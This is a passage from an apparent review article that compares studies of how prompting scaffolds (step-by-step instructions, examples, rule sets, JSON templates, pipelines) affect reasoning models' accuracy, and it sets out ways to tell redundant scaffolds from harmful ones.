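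The layout of the prompt may have contributed. Ge and colleagues used the plain labels "Question:" and "Answer:" for the four R1-trained models built on Qwen, and "User:" and "Assistant:" for the 8-billion-parameter one built on Llama. Without scaffolds, the Llama model had by far the best score on the AIME, solving 11 of 30 problems. It solved only 7 with five examples and 1 with the step-by-step sentence. One model and 30 problems are too few to be sure, and the same model gained from both scaffolds on an easier set. But the result suggests that many of the gains came from making up for a bad baseline prompt, so a user whose software already applies the model's normal template may not see them.

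Examples that show only answers are a different scaffold from worked examples. When Ariel and colleagues put five answer-only examples before each GSM8K question, the open-weight models they tested almost stopped writing out their working. The share of requested answers longer than 16 tokens fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, and accuracy fell by 5.67 points. With forced answers, which leave no room for working, the same examples raised accuracy by 2.87 points. A reported loss of accuracy from "examples" could therefore mean that the examples stopped a model from writing out its working, so readers need to know what the examples contained.

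### "Think step by step"

The simplest scaffold, an instruction to think step by step, has little effect on the accuracy of reasoning models. In a Wharton School report, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked models each GPQA Diamond question 25 times per prompt. The instruction raised average accuracy by 2.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, and lowered it by 3.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Responses took 20–80% longer, an increase of about 10 to 20 seconds.

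Gemini's loss is larger by a stricter measure, the share of questions it answered correctly in all 25 attempts, which fell by 13.1%. The instruction made the model less consistent, which matters to someone who will ask a question only once. Some general-purpose models also became less consistent, even though their average accuracy improved. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share of questions answered correctly in every attempt fell by 17.2%.

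In the Wharton study, the comparison prompt was an instruction to answer directly "without any explanation or thinking". A reasoning model can still write its usual trace after such an instruction, but the prompt isn't free-form. The gains for o3-mini and o4-mini could therefore shrink or disappear if the comparison prompt were just the question.

Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, tested more instructions on newer models. They compared eight prompting techniques on ten sets of multiple-choice questions, from medicine to industrial sensors, and applied the same procedure for extracting answers throughout. Their baseline asked for the answer letter alone. Five of the techniques asked for reasoning in some form:

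- the standard step-by-step sentence
- the same sentence with the role of a reliability engineer added
- a version that called for inductive reasoning
- an instruction to gather information, make a plan and then follow it
- a request to invent and solve similar questions first

In eight models or settings without a reasoning mode, the five prompts raised accuracy by 3.9 to 4.7 points, and the elaborate prompts did not score significantly higher than the simple sentence. In four reasoning models, two from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss series and two from Qwen3, all five prompts scored 0.1 to 0.5 points below the baseline, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

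This is good evidence that the instructions are redundant for such models, at least on multiple-choice questions. It is also evidence against serious harm. If telling a reasoning model to plan and then work in steps kept it from using a much better method, accuracy should have dropped noticeably, and the experiment could detect a three-point loss from another technique. Turning on reasoning mode raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 12.7 points, a much larger effect than any wording had, but it raised Claude Sonnet 4's by only 2.1.

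OpenAI's advice to drop "think step by step" for its o-series models makes sense as a way to save time and tokens. Its warning that the phrase can sometimes hinder performance has less support, since both o-series models in the Wharton study improved slightly with it. Meincke and colleagues give similar advice because the small gains may not justify the wait. They add that asking for a direct answer can do harm, because it may stop a model from reasoning as it otherwise would.

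Step-by-step instructions can reduce accuracy on some tasks. Ariel and colleagues cite a 2025 study of artificial grammars, in which models judged strings of symbols by unstated rules. Written reasoning lowered accuracy, and did so more for strong models than for the weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

### Rules and constraints

Detailed rules constrain a model more than an instruction to think does. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, Khan (2025) wrote a prompt called "Sculpting" that told the model it was a "pure mathematical reasoning engine". The model had to show every calculation using only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and it could not use outside common sense. Khan compared this prompt with a simple step-by-step instruction and the bare question on GSM8K.

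| Model and number of problems | Bare question | Step by step | Sculpting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o, 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5, 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5, 1,317 | 94.00% | 96.36% | 94.00% |

Khan calls the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 a "prompting inversion", because rules that helped the weaker model hindered the stronger one. In one problem, Ben's phone is "two times older" than Suzy's, which is one year old. With the simple instruction, GPT-5 interpreted this as two years old. With the rules, it interpreted the phrase literally, as one year plus two, and got the final answer wrong.

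The evidence for the GPT-5 half of the inversion is fairly solid. GPT-5 solved 31 fewer of the 1,317 problems with the rules than with the simple instruction, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. But it solved 1,238 problems both with the rules and with the bare question. Khan's result therefore shows that a rigid prompt can lose the benefit of a simple one, but not that it made GPT-5 less accurate than it was with the bare question.

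Khan's evidence from GPT-4o is weak. Khan ran each prompt once on 100 problems, and the advantage of the rules is only four answers. If the two prompts were equally good, four differences would all favour the same prompt about one time in eight. In one of the cases that Khan presents as a success for the rules, the simple instruction also led to the right answer.

Scoring may account for part of the difference on GPT-5 as well. Khan's program searched for the words "Final Answer" or a boxed number, and otherwise took the last number in the reply. The simple instruction included a request to state the answer clearly, and the bare question did not. The program would mark a correct reply wrong if it had neither marker and ended with another number, which seems more likely after a bare question.

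*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) also compared older and newer models, though not reasoning models. It had versions of three model families write 218 Python functions and ran tests to see whether the code worked. Structured prompts helped GPT-4o less than they helped GPT-3.5, or lowered its accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B still gained substantially from prompts that included examples, and from prompts that paired correct explanations with deliberately scrambled ones. Results for the Mistral models were mixed. So even on the same task, the benefit of scaffolds does not shrink at the same rate in all newer models.

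### Templates, self-checks and pipelines

The most elaborate template in these experiments produced the most favourable results. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AstroMind*, built a set of 399 questions about spacecraft. A model might have to work out from a satellite's orbit before and after a manoeuvre how much its speed changed, what the manoeuvre was for, or how much of a threat it posed. Their scaffold, the Reasoning Loop, takes the model through four phases:

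1. List every condition in the problem, including implicit ones such as a sensor's field of view.
2. Choose the formulas and explain why they apply, before calculating anything.
3. Carry out each step and check its units.
4. Ask whether the result is physically plausible, and go back to earlier assumptions if it isn't.

The loop was tested on three models with 8 billion parameters each. Qwen3 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, and Llama-3 is a general-purpose model.

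| | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of manoeuvre, accuracy | 38.1% → 38.5% | 50.0% → 50.9% | 19.7% → 21.2% |
| Level of threat, accuracy | 45.5% → 44.7% | 50.0% → 59.4% | 18.5% → 28.3% |
| Median error in numerical estimates | 5.0% → 1.6% | 100% → 0.5% | 99% → 100% |
| Quality of logic, out of 5 | 3.39 → 3.44 | 2.92 → 3.86 | 2.51 → 2.54 |

DeepSeek-R1 seems to benefit most, but the researchers also doubled its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, when they added the loop. Without the loop, R1 often filled the window with its trace and never answered. It responded to 99 of the 399 questions, compared with 248 with the loop and the larger window. The scores with and without the loop therefore cover different questions, and the estimate of R1's numerical error without the loop is based on five answers. Running the plain prompt in the larger window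 would show how much the loop contributed.

Qwen3's results are easier to interpret. The loop changed its accuracy on the two kinds of judgement by only one or two questions, but the median error of its numerical estimates fell from 5.0% to 1.6%. The scoring program could extract a usable number from only 85 of 241 answers without the loop and 89 with it, so some of the improvement may come from a different selection of questions. Still, Qwen3 improved on numerical estimates, where checks on units and plausibility are most relevant.

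Liu and colleagues conclude that the loop helps more when a model can already keep track of physical constraints. The numerical errors and logic scores fit that conclusion, but the threat-question scores don't, because Llama-3 handled the physics worst and still gained nearly ten points on those questions. The Qwen3 results don't support the argument against scaffolds, because forcing the model to plan, calculate and check in a fixed order did no visible damage and may have helped with calculation.

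Templates can also give a model something besides prose to work on. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, describes a method in which the model edits and extends a table as it reasons, and reports strong results on questions about tables. Other methods tie each step to facts in a database of relationships and check the proposed path before the model continues. These scaffolds give the model a place to store results or a way to test them, which it may not create without being asked.

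Adding text that the model wrote itself is riskier. In one technique in the ReasonLab study, the model writes a background document for the question and then uses it to answer. This lowered the accuracy of the four reasoning models by 2.95 points on average and did worse than the baseline in 29 of 40 combinations of model and question set. Preet and colleagues note that it is the only technique they tried that replaces the question's context instead of adding an instruction. Of the scaffolds they tried, it most clearly harmed the reasoning models.

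Little research has tested larger pipelines in this way. A 2026 study of agents, listed by Ariel and colleagues, found that an improved harness (the program that runs the model and its tools) helped mid-range models more than weaker or stronger ones. A harness also gives a model information and tools, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of reasoning structure alone.

### The newest models

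Nearly all these comparisons leave out the leading models of late 2026. GPT-5 is the strongest reasoning model tested both with and without a scaffold in any of the experiments. Preet and colleagues included GPT-5.4 and recent Claude models, but only with the plain prompt, because they couldn't hold the developers' server settings fixed while changing the technique.

Qwen4-Max, a 2026 flagship, comes closest to filling the gap. Ariel and colleagues found that, with its reasoning mode off, a step-by-step instruction raised the accuracy of its requested answers by 1.4 points on GSM8K and 8.0 points on BIG-Bench Hard. So even a very capable model can gain from the instruction when it isn't already reasoning at length. Users can no longer turn reasoning off in the flagships of three leading developers, so their situation is closer to that of the four reasoning models in ReasonLab.

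The table below gives changes in percentage points, except for the Wharton figures, which are in per cent as reported. Changes are measured against prompting with the question alone unless noted otherwise.

| Scaffold | Model and type | Task | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset examples (Pushkin and colleagues) | Mathstral-7B, domain-tuned | Grade-school maths | −11.8 to −9.6 |
| Model's own examples (Pushkin and colleagues) | Mathstral-7B, domain-tuned | Grade-school maths | −2.2 to +1.7 |
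| "Let's think step by step" (Pushkin and colleagues) | Mathstral-7B, domain-tuned | Grade-school maths | +2.3 |
| Dataset examples (Pushkin and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B, general-purpose | Grade-school maths | +10.7 to +13.0 |
| Examples (*Absurd World*) | DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | Absurd everyday situations | −12 to −2 |
| Five worked examples (Ge and colleagues) | R1-trained 32B model, reasoning | Competition maths | +33.3, from a very low start |
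| Five worked examples (Ge and colleagues) | R1-trained 8B model, reasoning | Competition maths | −13.4 |
| "Think step by step" (Meincke and colleagues) | o3-mini and o4-mini, reasoning | Graduate-level science | +2.9% and +3.1%, against a request for the answer alone |
| "Think step by step" (Meincke and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Graduate-level science | −3.3%, against a request for the answer alone |
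| Five reasoning prompts (Preet and colleagues) | Four open-weight reasoning models | Ten multiple-choice sets | −0.5 to −0.1, against a request for the answer alone; not significant |
| Background document written by the model (Preet and colleagues) | Four open-weight reasoning models | Ten multiple-choice sets | −2.95, against a request for the answer alone |
| Strict rules (Khan) | GPT-5, reasoning | Grade-school maths | 0.0; −2.4 against a step-by-step instruction |
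| Planning and self-checks (Liu and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Judgements about spacecraft | −0.7 to +0.4; numerical error also fell |

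## Why a scaffold might lower accuracy

Losses like Mathstral's with borrowed examples create a problem for the argument against scaffolds. People who make it often treat written reasoning as idle, meaning that the answer would be the same without it. But if the text is idle, a scaffold should be harmless:

1. If the written reasoning is idle, the model gives the same answer whatever the text contains.
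2. A scaffold affects the answer only by changing the text that the model writes.
3. A scaffold can therefore waste tokens and time, but it can't turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

So if a scaffold lowers accuracy, at least one of the first two statements is false. The simplest explanation is that the model uses what it writes. Anyone who cites the drop in accuracy as a reason to avoid scaffolds is therefore also citing evidence that the text affects the computation.

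One way around this is to reject the second statement, because the words of the prompt enter every forward pass and could distract the model directly. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports an effect that looks like this. Six models answered 300 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias in which a short passage sometimes contains the answer and sometimes doesn't. The number of calls stayed the same, but the review instructions varied in how strongly they warned about bias. Compared with a pass-through version, the strongest warnings lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 22.0 points for Mistral Large 2. Models increasingly replied that the question had no definite answer, even when the passage gave one. However, reviews also generate text, so the prompt may not be the only cause.

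The other possible explanation is that text can interfere even if the model doesn't normally need it, much as hearing someone read out numbers can disrupt mental arithmetic. The models that Cox and colleagues tested hardly needed written reasoning for questions about anachronisms, yet misleading reasoning often changed their answers. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tested how well 15 open-weight models recover from distracting text by other reasoners. Skill at solving problems evidently doesn't protect a model from being derailed, since AM-Thinking-32B, the best of them at mathematics, recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time.

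The argument against scaffolds is consistent if the model can reason well without writing out its steps and the scaffold's text interferes with that reasoning. If that is right, the model should do better when forced to answer immediately than when it follows the scaffold. But there are several other explanations for a loss of accuracy, and under each one a different change should restore it.

| Possible cause of the loss | Change that should restore accuracy |
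|---|---|
| The steps are in an unfamiliar style | Put the same steps in the model's own style |
| The model has to solve the problem and fill in a format at once | Let it reason freely, then format the result |
| The scaffold fixes steps too early or makes them too coarse | Allow smaller steps and let the model go back |
| The reasoning is too long | Remove the added steps |
| A pipeline loses information between calls | Pass the missing information on |
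| Verbal analysis makes the task harder | Have the model answer without written reasoning |

### Unfamiliar style

Mathstral lost almost nothing when its examples were its own solutions, which suggests that style affects accuracy. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested the effect of style within the reasoning trace. They chose problems that nine open-weight reasoning models had all solved, including 600 in mathematics. They cut each model's trace at five points, altered it in one of seven ways and let the model continue eight times. For one alteration, a second model reworded the trace up to the cut while trying to keep its content.

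The models usually recovered, even from false statements and unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs. Rewording caused the most consistent drop in accuracy, although accuracy generally stayed high. It also removed many expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". About 15% of sentences in unaltered traces expressed doubt, compared with 7% in the reworded text and 8% in what the models wrote next. Seven of the nine models then wrote 22–62% less than they had originally. They seem to have copied the confident tone of the reworded text and stopped checking their work.

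Adding "Wait" after the reworded text helped a little. On logic problems, the share that models solved in most of their attempts rose by 3.0 points when the cut came early and by 0.2 points when it came late. Similar gains followed some of the other alterations, so the result doesn't show that a lack of doubt explains the whole effect of rewording.

Von Recum and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish altered traces from unaltered ones. The probes were up to 99.6% accurate on reworded traces, much higher than on most other alterations. The researchers take this as a hint that models prefer their own style of reasoning. But different words are bound to produce different activations, and the probes don't show that the model uses the difference.

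The comparison with the other alterations is also uneven, because rewording replaced the whole trace up to the cut, whereas the others changed only the last step. A language model checked samples of the reworded traces and rated 7% in mathematics and 8% in logic as not equivalent to the originals, so some of the harm may have come from lost content.

Text written by another model did little damage in itself. The models still performed well after a correct step from a different model. QwQ-32B was right in most of its attempts on 97.1% of problems when it continued altered traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 99.3% when it continued its own altered traces. *Reasoning Relay* (2025) reports a much larger loss between model families. When Gemma-3-1B took over a solution from Llama-3.1-70B a quarter of the way through, accuracy was 36.2%, compared with 60.8% for Llama's own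 full solutions. But a 1-billion-parameter model would probably do worse than a 70-billion-parameter model whatever the style of the text.

### Divided effort

Many scaffolds require output that software can read, such as JSON, a format that puts each item in a labelled field. The model has to keep track of brackets and field names while it solves the problem. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, separated the effects of the format and the instructions by giving models 100 hard competition problems with three prompts. The first was a brief instruction to think step by step. The second was a detailed instruction to write, in ordinary prose, an analysis of the problem, the known values, an approach and checked steps. The third required the same content in JSON.

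| | Brief request | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The detailed instructions lowered the two weaker models' accuracy by 8 to 9 points even in prose, and JSON lowered it by another 19 to 28. Fan's explanation is that handling the format uses capacity that some models can spare but a model near its limit needs for the problem.

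Much of Haiku's loss came from the length limit, which cut off 49% of its JSON replies. When Fan quadrupled the limit, accuracy rose to 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit, and raising it hardly helped, so its loss looks like real degradation. In a separate set of runs, GPT-4o-mini scored 37.4% when it reasoned in JSON and 56.7% when it reasoned freely and then converted the result. The second score is close to the 59.6% it got without JSON, as expected if divided effort caused the loss. The two-stage prompt may also help in its own right, because GPT-4o did about five points better with it than with the brief request.

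It is less certain that scaffolds leave Sonnet's accuracy unchanged. Two later runs with the detailed JSON template scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in an earlier run. Fan attributes the change to the provider's servers, since Sonnet's other scores remained stable.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested four formats on a wider range of models. In six open-weight models with thinking mode off, a format significantly lowered accuracy in 72 of 144 comparisons and raised it in 4. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and blocking every token that would break the format lowered it by another 1.6.

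Turning on thinking mode nearly eliminated the accuracy loss on reasoning tasks, even though the prompt still requested a format. At most about 3% of the sentences in the traces mentioned the format. If the request's presence in the prompt had been enough to cause the loss, a trace without a required format should not have helped so much. The request seems to have lowered accuracy mainly by changing the visible reasoning.

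Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy, even with thinking mode off. One was Haiku 4.5, which had done badly in Fan's test. The losses were probably small because Lee and colleagues used simple templates. Haiku also did well in Fan's test, scoring 90.3%, when the JSON template had a single field for reasoning.

A reasoning model can solve the problem in its reasoning trace and format the answer afterwards, so splitting effort between the two tasks should harm it less than it harms other models. But if the argument against scaffolds is right, they should harm models trained to reason the most.

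### Steps fixed too early or too coarsely

Some templates require an answer before the model has worked it out. With a JSON template that contained only an answer field, GPT-4o solved 17.0% of Fan's problems. Adding a field for reasoning raised this to 58.7%. When Lee and colleagues used software to restrict GPT-5.4-nano to valid XML, another machine-readable format, its accuracy on competition mathematics fell by 59 points. The model sometimes wrote "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in the answer field instead of a solution.

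Other templates leave room for reasoning but combine several operations into one coarse step. When Fan made GPT-4o-mini submit its answer directly as input to a software tool, its typical reply shrank from 752 tokens to 328 and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. Lee and colleagues found that a format was most likely to turn a correct answer into a wrong one when it made the reply much shorter or much longer than usual. A model with an efficient internal method should cope well with coarse steps, because it could do the missing work in its activations, so harm from them suggests that the model needed the smaller steps.

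A scaffold can also discourage a model from checking its work and going back. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that changing the first word of the reasoning, for example to "Let" or "To", could determine whether a model went straight through a problem or revisited earlier steps. Backtracking helped with arithmetic under altered rules and hurt on factual questions, but by default the models tended to backtrack too little on the arithmetic and too much on the factual questions. A template that forbids backtracking could therefore help on some tasks and hurt on others. The result is also evidence against assuming that a model's default way of reasoning is its best.

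Lee and colleagues describe a case where a scaffold corrected a model's poor default approach. Given logic puzzles with no required format, Nemotron-3-nano often drew a table and filled it in before working through the clues, so early mistakes spread. Requiring JSON made it reason in order first, and its accuracy rose.

Even late in a trace, a reasoning model often abandons a wrong answer, though not always for the right one. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut the traces of five reasoning models three quarters of the way through and had the models write the rest again. They looked at problems that a model solved only some of the time. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B repeated 95.5% of its correct answers but only 61.7% of its wrong ones. Across all models and question sets, the models repeated between 14% and 62% of their wrong answers.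 A template that leaves no room for revision would remove the chance to abandon a wrong answer.

### Excess length

A scaffold that asks a model to restate, plan and check adds steps, and the model can make a mistake in each of them. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, studied tasks where a single slip ruins the result, such as rearranging a row of items by swapping neighbours. They assume that the chance of an error grows as the reasoning continues:

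error rate at step d = ε₀ + γd / L

Here ε₀ is the basic error rate, and γ/L is how much the rate rises with each step. The chance of completing m steps without an error is then at most:

exp(−mε₀ − γm(m + 1) / 2L)

For GPT-4o, the fitted values are ε₀ = 0.02 and γ/L = 0.001. The formula gives an accuracy of about 78% for 10 steps, 50% for 22 and 34% for 30, in line with what Guo and colleagues measured. In the main puzzle test, the twelve models fell below 50% accuracy at between 19 and 31 moves, with the reasoning model o3-mini staying above 50% for the most moves.

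Guo and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning causes the failures. But they varied the number of moves each puzzle required, so the longer traces came from harder puzzles. To show that excess length does harm, they would have to lengthen the reasoning on the same puzzle. They came closest to this when they encouraged models to reason at greater length, and accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.2 points, which could easily be chance. Telling the models how many moves they needed raised accuracy more, by 3.6 to 6.9 points, but they still failed to solve most of the long puzzles.

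If the formula also applied to steps that a template adds, stretching a 10-step solution to 20 steps would lower GPT-4o's accuracy from about 78% to 54%. That estimate holds only if the model has to track the exact position of every item through each added step. A restatement that the model can ignore should do much less damage. So far, the clearest harm from length is the kind seen with Haiku, when a reply hits its length limit before the model has finished.

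### Information lost between calls

A pipeline can lower accuracy just because the model answering a question doesn't see all of it. Gringras tested a common design called map-reduce, in which one model call splits a task into parts, separate calls handle the parts, and a final call combines the results. Six models answered four sets of safety questions, and the average share of answers scored as safe fell from 75.9% with a single call to 68.6% with the pipeline. The drop was largest on TruthfulQA, the set about common misconceptions, where accuracy fell from 83.5% to 64.2%.

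The workers usually didn't receive the answer options. In a sample of recorded calls, Gringras found signs of options in half of the inputs to the splitting call, but in only 8 of 423 worker inputs. The final call received the full question again and had to match the workers' free-form answers to the options. Gringras then gave the options to every worker and repeated the test on 200 questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ.

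| Correct answers out of 200 | Single call | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered 40–91% of the lost accuracy for four models and none of it for Llama 4. The workers also received a note to consider the options, and this note may account for some of the recovery. Something other than the missing options must explain Llama 4's loss and the rest of the other models' losses.

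Gringras also tried a step-by-step instruction in a single call, with the question left intact. This changed five models' scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by between 5.5 and 30.0 points on the same questions. Map-reduce's harm evidently didn't come from asking for extended reasoning.

Pipelines that keep the full question can still lower accuracy. In one pipeline, a second model call criticised the first answer. The average safety score fell by only 0.8 points, but accuracy on BBQ questions where the passage gives the answer fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. Missing answer options can't explain this drop. The critic had instructions to look for biased answers, so the more likely cause is the same excessive caution that the strong warnings produced.

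### Tasks that verbal analysis makes harder

People sometimes do worse at a task when they put their thinking into words. For example, describing a face can make it harder to recognise later. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and others, 2024) tested whether models have the same weakness, using six tasks from psychology. Written reasoning clearly lowered accuracy on three: judging strings by the unstated rules of an artificial grammar, recognising faces, and learning categories with exceptions. Results on the other three were mixed.

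The largest gap was 36.3 percentage points, on the grammar task, between the reasoning model o1-preview and GPT-4o answering directly. These are different models, so written reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

Later tests suggest the effect depends on the task. The harm from backtracking on factual questions in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* is a milder example, because the models still reasoned in writing and did better when their reasoning was short and direct. In Fan's experiments, the detailed JSON template raised Haiku's accuracy by 15 points on law questions, where examining the options one by one helped, and lowered it by 13 points on physics questions, which need a continuous derivation. Each figure comes from a single run on 100 questions.

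This explanation for lost accuracy is the closest to the argument against scaffolds. If a model judges a string better without writing, it must have a useful way to reach the answer through its activations, and the written analysis leads it away from using it. But general-purpose models show the effect too, so specialised training isn't needed to create this ability, and pretraining could be enough.

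### Whether the harm requires a streamlined pathway

The other explanations work even if the model has no efficient internal route, so the losses they describe would not be evidence that specialised training had created one. A model loses written steps it needs if an unfamiliar style makes it stop checking, or if it has to fit its reasoning into a few fields. A worker that never receives the answer options would struggle however it reasoned.

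In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) provide some evidence that training changes the path a model's activations take. They tracked activations in reasoning models and comparable instruction-tuned models as the models wrote out solutions, and corrected for the length of the text. In programming, harder problems were associated with more direct paths in the reasoning models than in the instruction-tuned models. The difference was less clear in mathematics and logic.

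But these models, like the two Llama models Anderson studied, were writing throughout, so a more direct path doesn't show that they could reach the answer without the written steps. Gjølbye and colleagues' method could still help test the argument by checking whether a scaffold makes the path less direct and whether accuracy falls on the same problems.

Such a test would first have to establish that the scaffold changed the reasoning. *ReasonIF* (2025) and *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) both found that reasoning models follow instructions about the form of their reasoning less reliably than instructions about their answer. A scaffold in the prompt may therefore leave the reasoning trace unchanged.

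## How to tell a redundant scaffold from a harmful one

Comparing a model's accuracy with and without a scaffold isn't enough to show what the scaffold did. If the two scores are the same, the model may have written equivalent reasoning without being asked, or it may not have needed to write any. If the score is lower with the scaffold, the model may have reasoned worse, or the scoring program may have failed to recognise correct answers.

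### Four cases

- Redundant instruction: the scaffold adds nothing because the model would write equivalent reasoning without it.
- Redundant text: the written reasoning adds nothing because the model would reach the same answer without writing it.
- Real degradation: the model loses correct answers because the scaffold made its reasoning worse.
- Apparent degradation: the score falls because of formatting, answer extraction or length limits, and the reasoning is intact.

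More than one case can apply to the same scaffold. If a scaffold lowers a score by five points, two might come from worse reasoning and three from unreadable answers. The same text may also be redundant on easy questions but essential on hard ones.

Limiting how much a model can write can cause either an apparent loss or a real one. If the limit cuts off a sound solution just before the answer, the loss is only apparent, and raising the limit recovers the answer. When Fan made GPT-4o-mini submit its answers directly to a software tool, the loss was real, because the model had nowhere to write its working and so did less reasoning.

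The table shows the results we would expect in each case. "Re-extracted" answers are taken from the same replies by a better method. "Length-matched filler" is irrelevant text that replaces the model's reasoning and has the same number of tokens.

| Measurement | Redundant instruction | Redundant text | Real degradation | Apparent degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form answers | Come with equivalent reasoning | As accurate as forced answers | More accurate than scaffolded answers | Seem more accurate than scaffolded answers |
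| Scaffolded answers | As accurate as free-form answers | As accurate as forced answers | Less accurate than free-form answers | Seem less accurate than free-form answers |
| Forced answers | Can be much less accurate than free-form answers | As accurate as free-form answers | Beat scaffolded answers if the scaffold disrupts a working internal route | No clear prediction |
| Re-extracted answers | Still no difference | Still no difference | The loss remains | The loss disappears |
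| Model's own examples | No difference | No difference | The loss shrinks if unfamiliar style caused it | The loss may shrink if the examples also fix the format |
| Length-matched filler | Can be much less accurate than free-form answers | As accurate as free-form answers | Usually less accurate than free-form answers | No clear prediction |

Forced answers do most to separate a redundant instruction from redundant text. Many published comparisons don't include them.

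### Requested and forced answers

Researchers usually measure the benefit of written reasoning as the difference between a model's accuracy when it reasons step by step and its accuracy when it answers directly. Ariel and colleagues examined 20 published comparisons of this kind and found that only four prevented the model from reasoning in its direct answers. In the other 16, the model could still write out its working, and if it did, the "direct" score would include some of the benefit the researchers wanted to measure.

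To find out how much this matters, Ariel and colleagues gave 29 open-weight models the same questions under three conditions. In the first, the prompt included "Let's think step by step", and in the second, it asked for the final answer without working. In the third, the researchers forced an answer by starting the model's reply with the opening of an answer box and letting the model add at most 16 tokens. They used 24 randomly drawn prompt templates so that quirks of wording would largely average out.

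A requested answer counted as long if it ran past 16 tokens, and w is the share of a model's answers that were long. On average, w was 43% on GSM8K, 43% on the competition problems of MATH-500 and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. Individual models ranged from 0% to 100% on GSM8K. A language model that read a sample of the answers found a reasoning step in at most 1% of the short ones and in 44–68% of the long ones. The other long answers mostly restated the question or added other padding, so w is an upper limit on how often a model reasons.

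The long answers were much closer in accuracy to step-by-step answers than to forced ones. On MATH-500, they were correct 38.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for step-by-step answers and 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions. Short requested answers were correct 24.3% of the time, close to the 27.9% for forced answers to those questions.

Models differ in how often they reason unasked, so which ones seem to benefit from reasoning depends on whether the direct answers used for comparison are requested or forced. Ariel and colleagues compared every pair of models to see which gained more from the step-by-step instruction. Switching from requested to forced answers reversed the order for about one pair in five (21% on MATH-500, 20% on GSM8K and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard). Changing only the prompt template reversed it for 4–8% of pairs.

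The switch also changed how the benefit of reasoning related to a model's ability. On MATH-500, each additional point of accuracy on forced answers was associated with about 1.07 more points of gain from reasoning. With requested answers, the figure was 0.03. Stronger models can therefore seem not to need written reasoning when they are already doing it without being told.

Qwen4-Max is the clearest example. On 398 MATH-500 problems, it gained 2.7 points over its requested answers and 16.0 over its forced ones, and 79% of its requested answers were long.

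A short calculation connects these figures. Let C be accuracy with step-by-step reasoning and F accuracy with forced answers. If long requested answers score like C and short ones like F, then:

requested accuracy = w × C + (1 − w) × F

C − requested accuracy = (1 − w) × (C − F)

For Qwen4-Max, the second line gives 16.0 × (1 − 0.79) ≈ 3.4 points, close to the observed gain of 2.7 (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9). The model's long answers therefore account for most of the difference between the two gains.

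The researchers also ran the model on 100 questions from each of four sets. The fourth, HotpotQA, contains questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. Its answers are often long names, so "long" means more than 64 tokens for this set.

| Question set | Long requested answers | Gain over requested | Gain over forced | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76% | 1.4 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
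| MATH-500 | 76% | 3.3 | 15.0 | 3.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39% | 8.0 | 16.2 | 9.9 |
| HotpotQA | 1% | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The correction works less well as a general method. Of the 406 pairs among the 29 models, it cut the number ordered wrongly from 84 to 24 on MATH-500, but only from 83 to 48 on GSM8K. It didn't help on HotpotQA. Reasoning added a median of 0.7 points there, so small accidental differences could reorder the models, and reply length was a poor indicator of whether a model had reasoned.

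The gain of 2.7 points is small because Qwen4-Max usually reasons in writing whether or not the prompt tells it to. The instruction is nearly redundant, but the written reasoning still contributes a lot to the model's accuracy. Some of the text is probably redundant too, since the model's forced answers were right on 84% of the 100 competition problems. The 16 points come from the problems where the model needs the text.

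### What forcing an answer does to a model

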